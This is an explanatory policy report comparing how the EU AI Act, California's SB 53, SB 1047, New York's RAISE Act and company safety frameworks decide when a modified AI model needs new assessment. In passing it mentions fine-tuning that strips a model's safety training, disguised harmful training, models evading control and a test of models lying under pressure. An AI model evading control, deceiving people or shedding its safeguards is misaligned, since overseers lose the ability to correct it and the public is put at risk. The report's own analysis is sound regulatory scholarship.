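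*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion for whether a system is still the same one. Its function, the requirements it must meet and the degree to which it meets them must all be unchanged. In Ferrario's example, a provider retrains hospital triage software overnight for about a month after a disease outbreak and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make further changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. By Ferrario's criterion it probably isn't, unless the provider had planned for these changes. If the hospital engineers' changes were the substantial ones, Article 25 could make the hospital the provider and therefore responsible for the new assessment.

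CERRE cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as substantial. CERRE recommends that it leave routine updates out, and perhaps add a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial one. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to CERRE's project, and they would benefit from a lenient rule, though CERRE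 states that they bear no responsibility for the paper.)

### Why this test does not require dangerous capability evaluations

A conformity assessment checks a system against its intended purpose. If a vendor gives a recruitment tool access to the web, the new assessment has to establish whether the tool still ranks candidates accurately and fairly, and whether a person can overrule it. The requirements do not oblige anyone to test whether the model inside the tool can now break into other companies' computers. The Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems is about protecting the tool from attackers.

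The substantial modification test usually doesn't apply to general-purpose assistants. CERRE points out that they have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline for comparison. A company could connect such an assistant to a command line and double its success rate at hacking without making a substantial modification, because the assistant was never a high-risk system. But a customer that uses the same assistant to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even if the assistant is no more capable than before.

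### The one-third rule for models

The test for models comes from the European Commission's guidelines, in paragraphs 57 to 68 of the adopted text. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider, and not acting for it, who changes a general-purpose AI model. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider only when its work significantly alters the range of tasks the model can perform, how capable it is, or the systemic risk it poses. As an indicative sign of such a change, it uses compute:

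compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the original model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to do so, but not if it uses 5 × 10^24.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold from the Act or the guidelines in its place. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit for the modification's compute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The guidelines treat a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

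| Original model | Compute used to modify it | Line | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the modifier cannot know or estimate this | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the modifier cannot know or estimate this | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

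The same modification can therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on what it can find out about the original model. The thresholds differ by a factor of three for the larger model in the table and eighty for the smaller one. Original providers must give customers information about a model's architecture, parameters and training data, but their compute figures go into separate documentation that authorities receive on request. A modifier that wants to use the higher threshold will often have to estimate the original compute itself or negotiate for the figure. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to deal with these risks by contract, and a clause requiring the provider to disclose its compute would be an obvious addition.

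The Commission made the line relative to the original because a given amount of extra data costs more compute on a bigger model. For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 330 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 6 × 3.3 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original provider's depends only on how many tokens each trained on. Under the one-third rule, the modifier becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did, which here means more than 5 trillion. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each contains 100 million tokens, so one pass through it uses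 one fifty-thousandth of the threshold compute.

It is unclear how strictly the one-third compute threshold applies. The guidelines call it indicative and add that the Commission will always have to assess individual cases. Under that wording, a modification that used 20% of the original model's compute and tripled its score on hacking tests could still make the modifier a provider. But the European Commission's General FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also presents the figure as a fixed limit. A company just below it would have good reason to think it had not become a provider.

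### How estimation errors affect the ratio

The one-third rule uses the ratio of two estimates. The Commission allows an error of 30% in each, so the error in the ratio can be larger than the error in either estimate.

Suppose a modifier estimates that it used 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP on an original of 3 × 10^25, a ratio of 0.25. With the permitted error, the modification could have used anything from 5.25 to 9.75 × 10^24, and the original anything from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25. The true ratio is then somewhere between these two extremes:

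- lowest: 5.25 × 10^24 ÷ 3.9 × 10^25 ≈ 0.13
- highest: 9.75 × 10^24 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25 ≈ 0.46

A modifier that reports a ratio of 0.25 could be well below or well above the threshold. By the same calculation, a modifier can be sure it is below the threshold only if its reported ratio is about 0.18 or less, and sure it is above only if the ratio is about 0.62 or more.

These are the worst cases because they require the two errors to go in opposite directions. A modifier can usually measure its own compute fairly accurately from the hours its chips ran. If that figure is exact and only the original's is uncertain, a reported ratio of 0.25 means a true ratio between 0.19 and 0.36, which still includes the one-third threshold. A company that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must then notify the Commission and report, to two significant figures, the compute that triggered the duty.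 That is more precision than a 30% margin of error supports.

### Which compute counts

The guidelines define training compute in two ways, depending on the model. For a model with systemic risk, or when a company is working out whether a model has systemic risk, training compute is all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, as it does for a provider's own updates. For any other model, training compute covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the weights.

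Under the broad definition, reinforcement learning can use far more compute than the weight updates alone. Suppose a modifier takes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has it attempt millions of programming tasks, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the attempts and 3 × 10^24 on updating the weights. The attempts count because the learning depends on them, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the threshold of 10^25, a third of the original model's training compute, so the modifier becomes a provider. If only the updates counted, the modifier would be at less than a third of the threshold.

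Under the narrow definition, a company modifying a smaller model may be able to use a lot of compute and still stay below the line. Suppose the original model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the line at 10^24, and the modifier uses 2 × 10^24 on attempts and 5 × 10^23 on updates. If the attempts do not contribute "directly" to the updates, only the 5 × 10^23 counts, and the modifier stays below the line despite using 83% as much compute as the original. But the attempts arguably do contribute directly, since the updates depend on them.

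Distillation also follows the same accounting as for a provider's own models, so the compute that trained the larger model does not count. If a modifier generated private training text with a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, then trained a small open model on that text, it would count its own training and, under the broad definition, the generation of the text, but none of the 10^26 FLOP. This is reasonable, because otherwise every small model distilled from one that large would exceed the threshold for systemic risk. But the compute total may be a poor measure of how much ability the small model gained from the large one.

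Under the guidelines, when a company starts from an existing model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total.

### The cumulative rule in the draft

Under the EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, a company that modified a model with systemic risk would have become the provider of such a model if the modification used more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. That was a third of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, whereas the final text uses a third of the original model's compute. Orrick's comparison of the two texts treats the one-third threshold as unchanged, but for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the change raised the threshold from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company can now use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without becoming a provider, although a new model trained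 with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to have systemic risk.

The draft also had a rule for original models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier knew the original's training compute, or could reasonably be expected to know it, it had to add its own compute to that figure. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier was presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office explained that nobody would otherwise have assessed such a model, because the original had been too small to need a systemic-risk assessment.

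The final guidelines do not repeat this rule in their section on modifiers. If a company uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the company would have had the full systemic-risk duties under the draft. But the modification used only 2.5 ÷ 8 = 0.31 of the original training compute, just below a third, so by the final text's indicative criterion the company isn't a provider at all. The original provider isn't responsible either, because it did not make the change.

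The more natural reading is that nobody has to assess this model unless the Commission steps in. The Commission included an explicit cumulative rule in its draft and then left it out, and its FAQ presents one third as the limit. One could still argue that the duties apply, because the modified model inherits its predecessor's compute, which puts it over the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could treat crossing that threshold as a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider despite the ratio. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

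The gap is fairly narrow, affecting only originals that used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the original used C FLOP, the largest modification within the one-third line brings the total to 4C/3, which exceeds 10^25 only if C is more than 7.5 × 10^24. The gap is widest just below 10^25, where a modifier could add almost 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 to avoid the systemic-risk duties produces an original in this range.

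### What a new provider must do

If the original model does not have systemic risk, and the modified model does not reach 10^25 FLOP in total, the new provider's duties do not include testing for dangerous capabilities. It must document the modification, including any new sources of training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, but both can be limited to the data it used for the modification. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Some of these duties do not apply if the company releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence.

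If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier, as the new provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the same Article 55 duties as the original provider, including adversarial testing. A modifier that follows the Code of Practice would therefore need a full assessment and its own Model Report before release. It can ask for the same exemption as an original provider, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for one.

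The draft stated that in such cases a modifier must assess the whole model anew, using whatever information is available about the original. The final text does not repeat this, but the only place it limits a provider's duties to the modification is its discussion of ordinary general-purpose models. A duty to assess only the modification would also be hard to carry out. If a fine-tuned model can design a working cyberattack, the evaluation can't show how much of that ability came from the modifier's training and how much was there before.

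The modifier may have little information from the original provider. For high-risk systems, Article 25 obliges the original provider to give a new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The guidelines' section on modified models contains no comparable duty, and model providers do not have to give their customers the results of their safety evaluations.

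According to CERRE, a company that uses its own modified model only for internal processes is normally exempt from these duties, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The original model's age can also matter, because the extension to August 2027 for models released before August 2025 may not cover third parties that modify them. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes such a model seems to have had duties since August 2025. It may therefore have to assess its version two years before the original provider must assess the original.

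### Control of the weights and fine-tuning through an API

Many companies fine-tune models without having a copy of them. They upload training examples through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The developer runs the training on its own computers, keeps the new weights, and gives the customer access to the modified model. A footnote in the guidelines leaves open which of the two companies is modifying the model. The Commission will decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

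Who counts as the modifier can decide whether anybody has to assess the fine-tuned version. If the developer does, the version is part of its own model's lifecycle, and its systemic-risk duties cover the version however little compute the fine-tuning used. If the customer does, the one-third rule applies. An ordinary fine-tuning job uses thousands of times less compute than that threshold, so the customer would have no duties as a provider. The developer would still have to consider what customers might do with the fine-tuning service when it assesses its original model.

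Control of the weights is a sensible criterion because the company that has it can screen the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. These powers are useful because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it to. Williams and colleagues cite experiments that found this, and others on customers who disguise harmful training.

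A developer that publishes its weights loses this control. Cognition, for example, trained Kimi K3 further to make SWE-2, so it looks like a downstream modifier. Whether Cognition became a provider under the indicative criterion would depend on how much compute it used compared with Kimi K3's original training, not on SWE-2's gains on coding tests.

### Is one third too high?

The Commission set a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". There is a good practical case for a high threshold, because downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and if every fine-tuning job made someone a provider, the AI Office would receive far more paperwork than it could review.

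A high compute threshold also singles out companies that can afford a full assessment. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need 10^6 seconds, or nearly 12 days, to use 10^25 FLOP, and a company that can run it for that long can probably pay for the assessment.

However, a developer can make a model more dangerous in less than 12 days on such a cluster. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For an original of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10^23, which the same cluster would use in a little over eight hours. Tools and better prompting use no training compute, so they can never reach the threshold, however much they improve the model.

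In its April draft, the AI Office assumed, without offering evidence, that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. Williams and colleagues had argued a month earlier that modifiers can raise risk by improving a model's capabilities or by removing its safeguards, and that either can happen by accident. Removing safeguards can be very cheap, and it gives users access to abilities that the original provider had tried to block, even if it doesn't make the model more capable.

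Compute is also a poor guide to which modifications are dangerous. Suppose one company continues training a model with systemic risk on Estonian and Latvian text, using 40% of the original's compute. It must run a full set of dangerous capability evaluations, which will probably find little new. If another company fine-tunes the same model on examples of working cyberattacks, using 0.5% of the original's compute, it has no duty to test anything.

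The best defence of the one-third threshold is that the original provider should already have tested for modifications below it. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that it often can for smaller ones. If the provider of a large model tests a version without safeguards that has been fine-tuned on hacking tasks, its assessment already covers much of what the second company might achieve.

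This defence is weaker for original models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, whose providers have no duty to assess systemic risk, and for techniques invented after the provider's tests. When a new technique appears, a provider can retest its model, but it can restrict access only if it has not published the weights.

### Options for regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues examine this division of responsibility in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, focusing on the EU and the UK. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including by building software around it, which is a wider group than the one-third rule can cover. They compare three approaches.

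A law could directly require downstream developers who modify a model to test for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents. A regulator could then intervene with the company that caused the problem. But modifiers are numerous and spread around the world, and some would lack the access or information to assess the underlying model. The law would need criteria to identify the few likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and badly chosen criteria would burden small companies for little benefit.

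**Regulating upstream developers.** A law could instead require the original developer to guard against modification, for example by building in safeguards or limiting what customers can change. This would concentrate the duties on a few well-resourced companies. But no developer can predict every modification, a regulator might have no power over a modifier when the original safeguards failed, and developers might respond by restricting harmless uses.

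**Relying on existing law and guidance.** Instead of adding regulation, governments could clarify how tort law (the law on compensation for harm) applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. This keeps regulation narrow but may not be enough to control the risks. It can also operate alongside the one-third rule. The Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act and don't affect liability law, so a modifier below the threshold, at 31% for example, may have no duties as a provider but still be liable for harm its model causes.

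Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. They expect regulation of upstream developers to be necessary, and recommend that it include some requirements on modification risk. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's rules broadly follow this order. They place most of the burden on providers of models with systemic risk and regulate modifiers directly only above the one-third compute threshold. But the EU selects those modifiers by compute, while Williams and colleagues want to select them by how much they can increase risk.

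Their advice to monitor modifiers is hard to carry out under the current rules. A company whose modification falls below the one-third threshold does not have to notify the Commission, and the original provider may not know about the modification, especially if it published the weights. If such modifications were making models much more dangerous, the AI Office might first learn of it from a serious incident.

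## "Substantially modified" models in US state laws

California leaves most of the decision about which model changes bring new duties to the developer, whereas the EU decides based on who made the change and how much compute it took. Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The wording resembles the EU's test for high-risk systems, but the two laws are unrelated.

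The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not define "substantially modified." It instead requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report.

### Which models SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies.

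Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law doesn't cover the model. Six months later, the company does another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. On the natural reading, the company is now deploying a new frontier model and must publish a report, however small it thinks the change is. Each later update modifies an existing frontier model, so the company must decide whether the modification is substantial.

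The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross that threshold soon.

The definition of a developer narrows the law further. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the definition of a frontier model. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^25, the result is still a frontier model. But the start-up has supplied only a tenth of the required compute, so it probably isn't a frontier developer and doesn't owe a report. One could argue that the original run counts towards the start-up's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes it. The EU's one-third rule would also exclude the start-up,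 because the threshold for this model would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### A duty to publish, without a list of tests

What the report must contain depends on the company's revenue. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise four things:

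- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps they took to follow their framework.

A system card with this information is enough. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

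SB 53 does not require any particular evaluation or set a minimum for how often a company must test. The summary covers the assessments a company carried out under its own framework, so its content depends on what the company promised to do. The company must comply with that framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't.

Suppose a company's framework promises a full assessment every January and smaller checks when the company sees fit. In June the company releases a version with three months of extra reinforcement learning. If it considers the change substantial, it has to publish a report, but the report can summarise January's results and state that no outside evaluator took part. Readers would at least learn that nobody had retested the model. If the company considers the change minor, it doesn't have to publish anything.

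The duty also applies only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

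### What could count as a modification

SB 53 gives little indication of which changes count as substantial modification. Its rule for counting compute mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests changes to the weights. But the law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its inputs, which is broad enough to include the tools around the weights. Sun and colleagues found the same confusion of model and system across regulatory documents. In SB 53, this confusion affects whether connecting a model to a command line can ever require a report.

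It is just as unclear whether giving a model more computing power at the time of use counts as a substantial modification. A company that reused an old system card today, as OpenAI did for o3-pro before the law applied, could argue that it had not modified the model, and the statute offers little to settle the question. Wider access is even harder to fit under the phrase "substantially modified". If a company opens a model to the public after restricting it to vetted businesses, many more people can misuse it, but the model itself hasn't changed.

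Only large developers must explain what they count as a substantial modification. A company with $200 million in revenue must publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified frontier model, but it doesn't have to publish a framework that defines "substantially." The section on civil penalties also covers only large developers.

By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover "substantially modified". For each definition, the department must consider how simple it is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test that a company writes for itself and applies in private would be hard for outsiders to verify.

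The department's recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on reliability because it does not require continuous validation or monitoring for drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. It also notes that California has no dedicated regulator for the law. These gaps make the company's own test more important, since no state body routinely checks a model between reports.

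### Two frameworks at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for legal compliance alongside the voluntary policy they had already published. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the framework California requires, and the company keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own practices, which are sometimes broader.

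The split matters because a company can be penalised for failing to comply with its "frontier AI framework", which most naturally means the document it has designated for that purpose. Anthropic's promise to analyse any public model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones and OpenAI's promise to cover incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains are both in voluntary policies. Unless the compliance documents repeat or incorporate these promises, breaking one might not violate SB 53. A company could still be liable for materially false or misleading public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits separately.

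Anthropic's compliance framework reached version 2 on 24 July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) reproduces its changelog, whose entries concern the definitions of dangerous capability levels and some terminology. None mentions modified models. Zhu also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't compare the texts to check the changelog.

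### The tests companies have written

OpenAI's compliance framework does not state when a model counts as substantially modified. The section on model reporting comes closest. It adopts the Code of Practice's rule for models subject to the EU AI Act, under which OpenAI will update its report if something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's examples include integrations with its own systems that materially increase risk.

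OpenAI would probably apply the same criteria in California, because it sells largely the same models there and in the EU. But the framework limits this commitment to models under the EU Act. For other models, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model. The framework's last section describes how OpenAI revises the framework, including who can propose a change and which board committee sees it, but contains no comparable procedure for deciding whether a model has changed.

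OpenAI's wording also loosens one of the EU rules it is meant to implement. The Code exempts a model that has not changed from the six-monthly report, while OpenAI's version exempts one whose capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI could therefore skip the report after several small improvements by treating each as immaterial. The published document is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI submits to the AI Office, so the full text may be stricter.

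xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has moved from numbers to judgement. In the framework it published at the end of 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53 and set two conditions for deploying a system. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and its dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, had to be below 1 in 2. The framework had no test for modified models, but the conditions would have caught some bad updates. A version that answered 6% of the restricted queries, up from 4%, would have failed.

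The replacement, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, contains neither figure. xAI promises to evaluate models before wider release and to run a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It "may" also run smaller evaluations at trigger points such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. xAI still does not explain when a model counts as substantially modified. On a literal reading, a company that assessed its models in July could release several stronger versions before the next full assessment.

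Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of which dates from April 2026, is the most explicit of the three. It commits Meta to publish a preparedness report, its equivalent of a system card, when it releases:

- a frontier model that it has pre-trained from scratch;
- a significant update that used substantially more compute than the cumulative total for the last version with a published report, or that crossed a risk threshold;
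- an existing model with significant changes that materially increase its dangerous capabilities. These can include new tools, agent software or new types of input, such as images.

Meta can also publish a report whenever it thinks one is appropriate. The whole list applies "as appropriate", so the company has some discretion over all of it.

| Company | Criterion for a new or updated report | Can someone measure it? | Who decides |
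|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | New pre-training run | Yes | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |
| Meta | Substantially more cumulative compute than the last reported version | Compute yes, "substantially" no | Same |
| Meta | Material increase in dangerous capabilities, including through tools | Only by testing, and "material" has no number | Same |
| OpenAI | Case for accepting the risks materially undermined (EU models) | Only by judgement | OpenAI, with no role named for this decision |
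| xAI | No criterion for modified models; a full assessment at least yearly | The date, yes | xAI, with no role named for this decision |

Meta's compute criterion deals well with repeated updates because its baseline is the last version with a published report, so small increases add up until one of them requires a new report.

However, the capability criterion does not specify a baseline. Under another section, "non-material" modifications that increase capabilities, including fine-tuning and new tools, are presumed to keep the underlying model's risk level. Suppose a hacking score rises from 20 to 23, then 26, then 29. If Meta regards each three-point gain as non-material, every version can inherit the first one's rating. Meta would have to test each version, or at least estimate the gain, to know that the presumption was safe.

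OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar assumption. According to a footnote that Zhu cites, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards. This is reasonable for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable, but less so for fine-tuning a model that was just below the threshold.

A review of the April 2026 version of Google's safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds it improved overall but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

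### One update, three answers

The differences appear when a company adds a tool to a model. Suppose a frontier model already has a published report, and its developer connects it to a command line without further training. Its success rate on hacking tasks then rises from 30% to 60%.

Meta's criteria list tools that run code as an example of a change that can require a report, and doubling the success rate would be hard to call immaterial. OpenAI's criteria would require an updated report for the EU if the new integration materially increased risk, but the framework does not specify what would happen in California. Under xAI's criteria, the company might run a smaller evaluation, and it could also leave the full assessment until its yearly date.

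Companies publish more than their written tests require. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives a point release its own safety assessment, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Anthropic also publishes system cards for point releases. Companies face commercial pressure to do this because customers expect documentation with a new model. That pressure is weakest for changes that come without a new name, such as quiet changes to a model's tools or effort settings, which attract less attention than a launch.

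### SB 1047 set a number

California's legislature had already set numerical thresholds in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible.

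SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of its compute threshold, close to the one third that the European Commission later chose for downstream modifiers. But its figure was a fixed amount of compute, like the thresholds in the Commission's April 2025 draft, so it would have been only 3% of the compute of a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The $10 million condition would have had little effect at first. The bill's main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of 10^18 operations per dollar. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. The price of compute would have had to fall by more than two-thirds before a company could reach the compute threshold for less than $10 million.

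SB 1047 used this threshold mainly to settle who was responsible for a modified model, not to decide whether developers had to assess an update. The bill required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause or enable critical harm before making the model or a derivative publicly available. It also required their testing procedures to address the risks of modifications after training.

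SB 53 also dropped much of the rest of SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen lists annual third-party audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down fully among the dropped requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that penalties under SB 1047 could reach 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could have been $10 million. SB 53 caps each violation at $1 million.

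Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because of its thresholds. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold and removed the fine-tuning threshold.

### The case for leaving the definition open

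The best argument for an open definition is that nobody yet knows which number to use. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* supports minimum standards but warns that safety practices are still at an early stage. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require companies to update a system card when a model is "substantially revised", again without giving a figure. A later version asks for standards flexible enough to change as agreement on best practice emerges.

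Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives a similar reason for its design, which lets the company adopt better evaluation methods as they mature. The known gaps in compute thresholds support this caution, because a threshold written into law would be slow to correct. Companies can revise their tests in weeks, as long as they publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

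Anthropic, like any developer, benefits from flexible rules, but the argument still has merit. The arrangement also lets outsiders compare tests if each company publishes a specific one, and a regulator could later adopt whichever works best.

That depends on companies writing specific tests, and so far their record is poor. OpenAI and xAI have published compliance frameworks without one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds more broadly that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions. An open definition is defensible if companies make it specific, but otherwise the public has no specific standard, in statute or company policy, to hold them to.

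A legislature could also require each company to state a baseline, a measure and a person responsible, without setting a numerical threshold. SB 53 requires a framework to describe "how" the company determines that a model is substantially modified. This arguably already requires companies to give some explanation, and a court or the Attorney General could read it that way.

### Challenging a company's decision

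Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. An outsider who suspects that a company wrongly called an update minor can complain, but the company holds the evidence. If it published no report, outsiders may have no public test results to dispute, and if its framework doesn't say how to decide whether a modification is substantial, they have no written standard to compare the decision with.

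A challenge is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Evaluation teams would often know whether a model had improved sharply since its last report. An employee at Meta could point to a compute ratio or a new tool, whereas one at xAI would first have to argue about what "substantially modified" means.

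xAI's June revision shows how a similar argument might go. Zhu traced 34 material changes to the commitments in the previous version and classed 71% of them as weakenings or removals, but found no published account of the revision from the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" to its framework. Either the changes were not material in the statute's sense, which it does not define, or xAI owed the public an explanation. Zhu's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, while the law's applies to the framework as a whole, so the study can't settle the question.

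The size of the penalty may also matter. In the earlier illustration, a full assessment cost $5 million, five times the maximum penalty for one violation. A company that looked only at those figures might prefer to risk a fine. However, several violations could each bring a penalty, and a public case about an untested model would probably cost the company more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

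New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the compute for producing it cost more than $5 million. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. Under its compute definition, a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs using 10^25 FLOP would normally fall outside the law, even if it inherits much of the larger model's hacking skill.

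Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Because the amendments were based on SB 53, New York is likely to face the same question of when an updated model counts as a modified one. New York has also created an office to oversee the law, which may ask companies for their reasoning. California's law does not provide for this.

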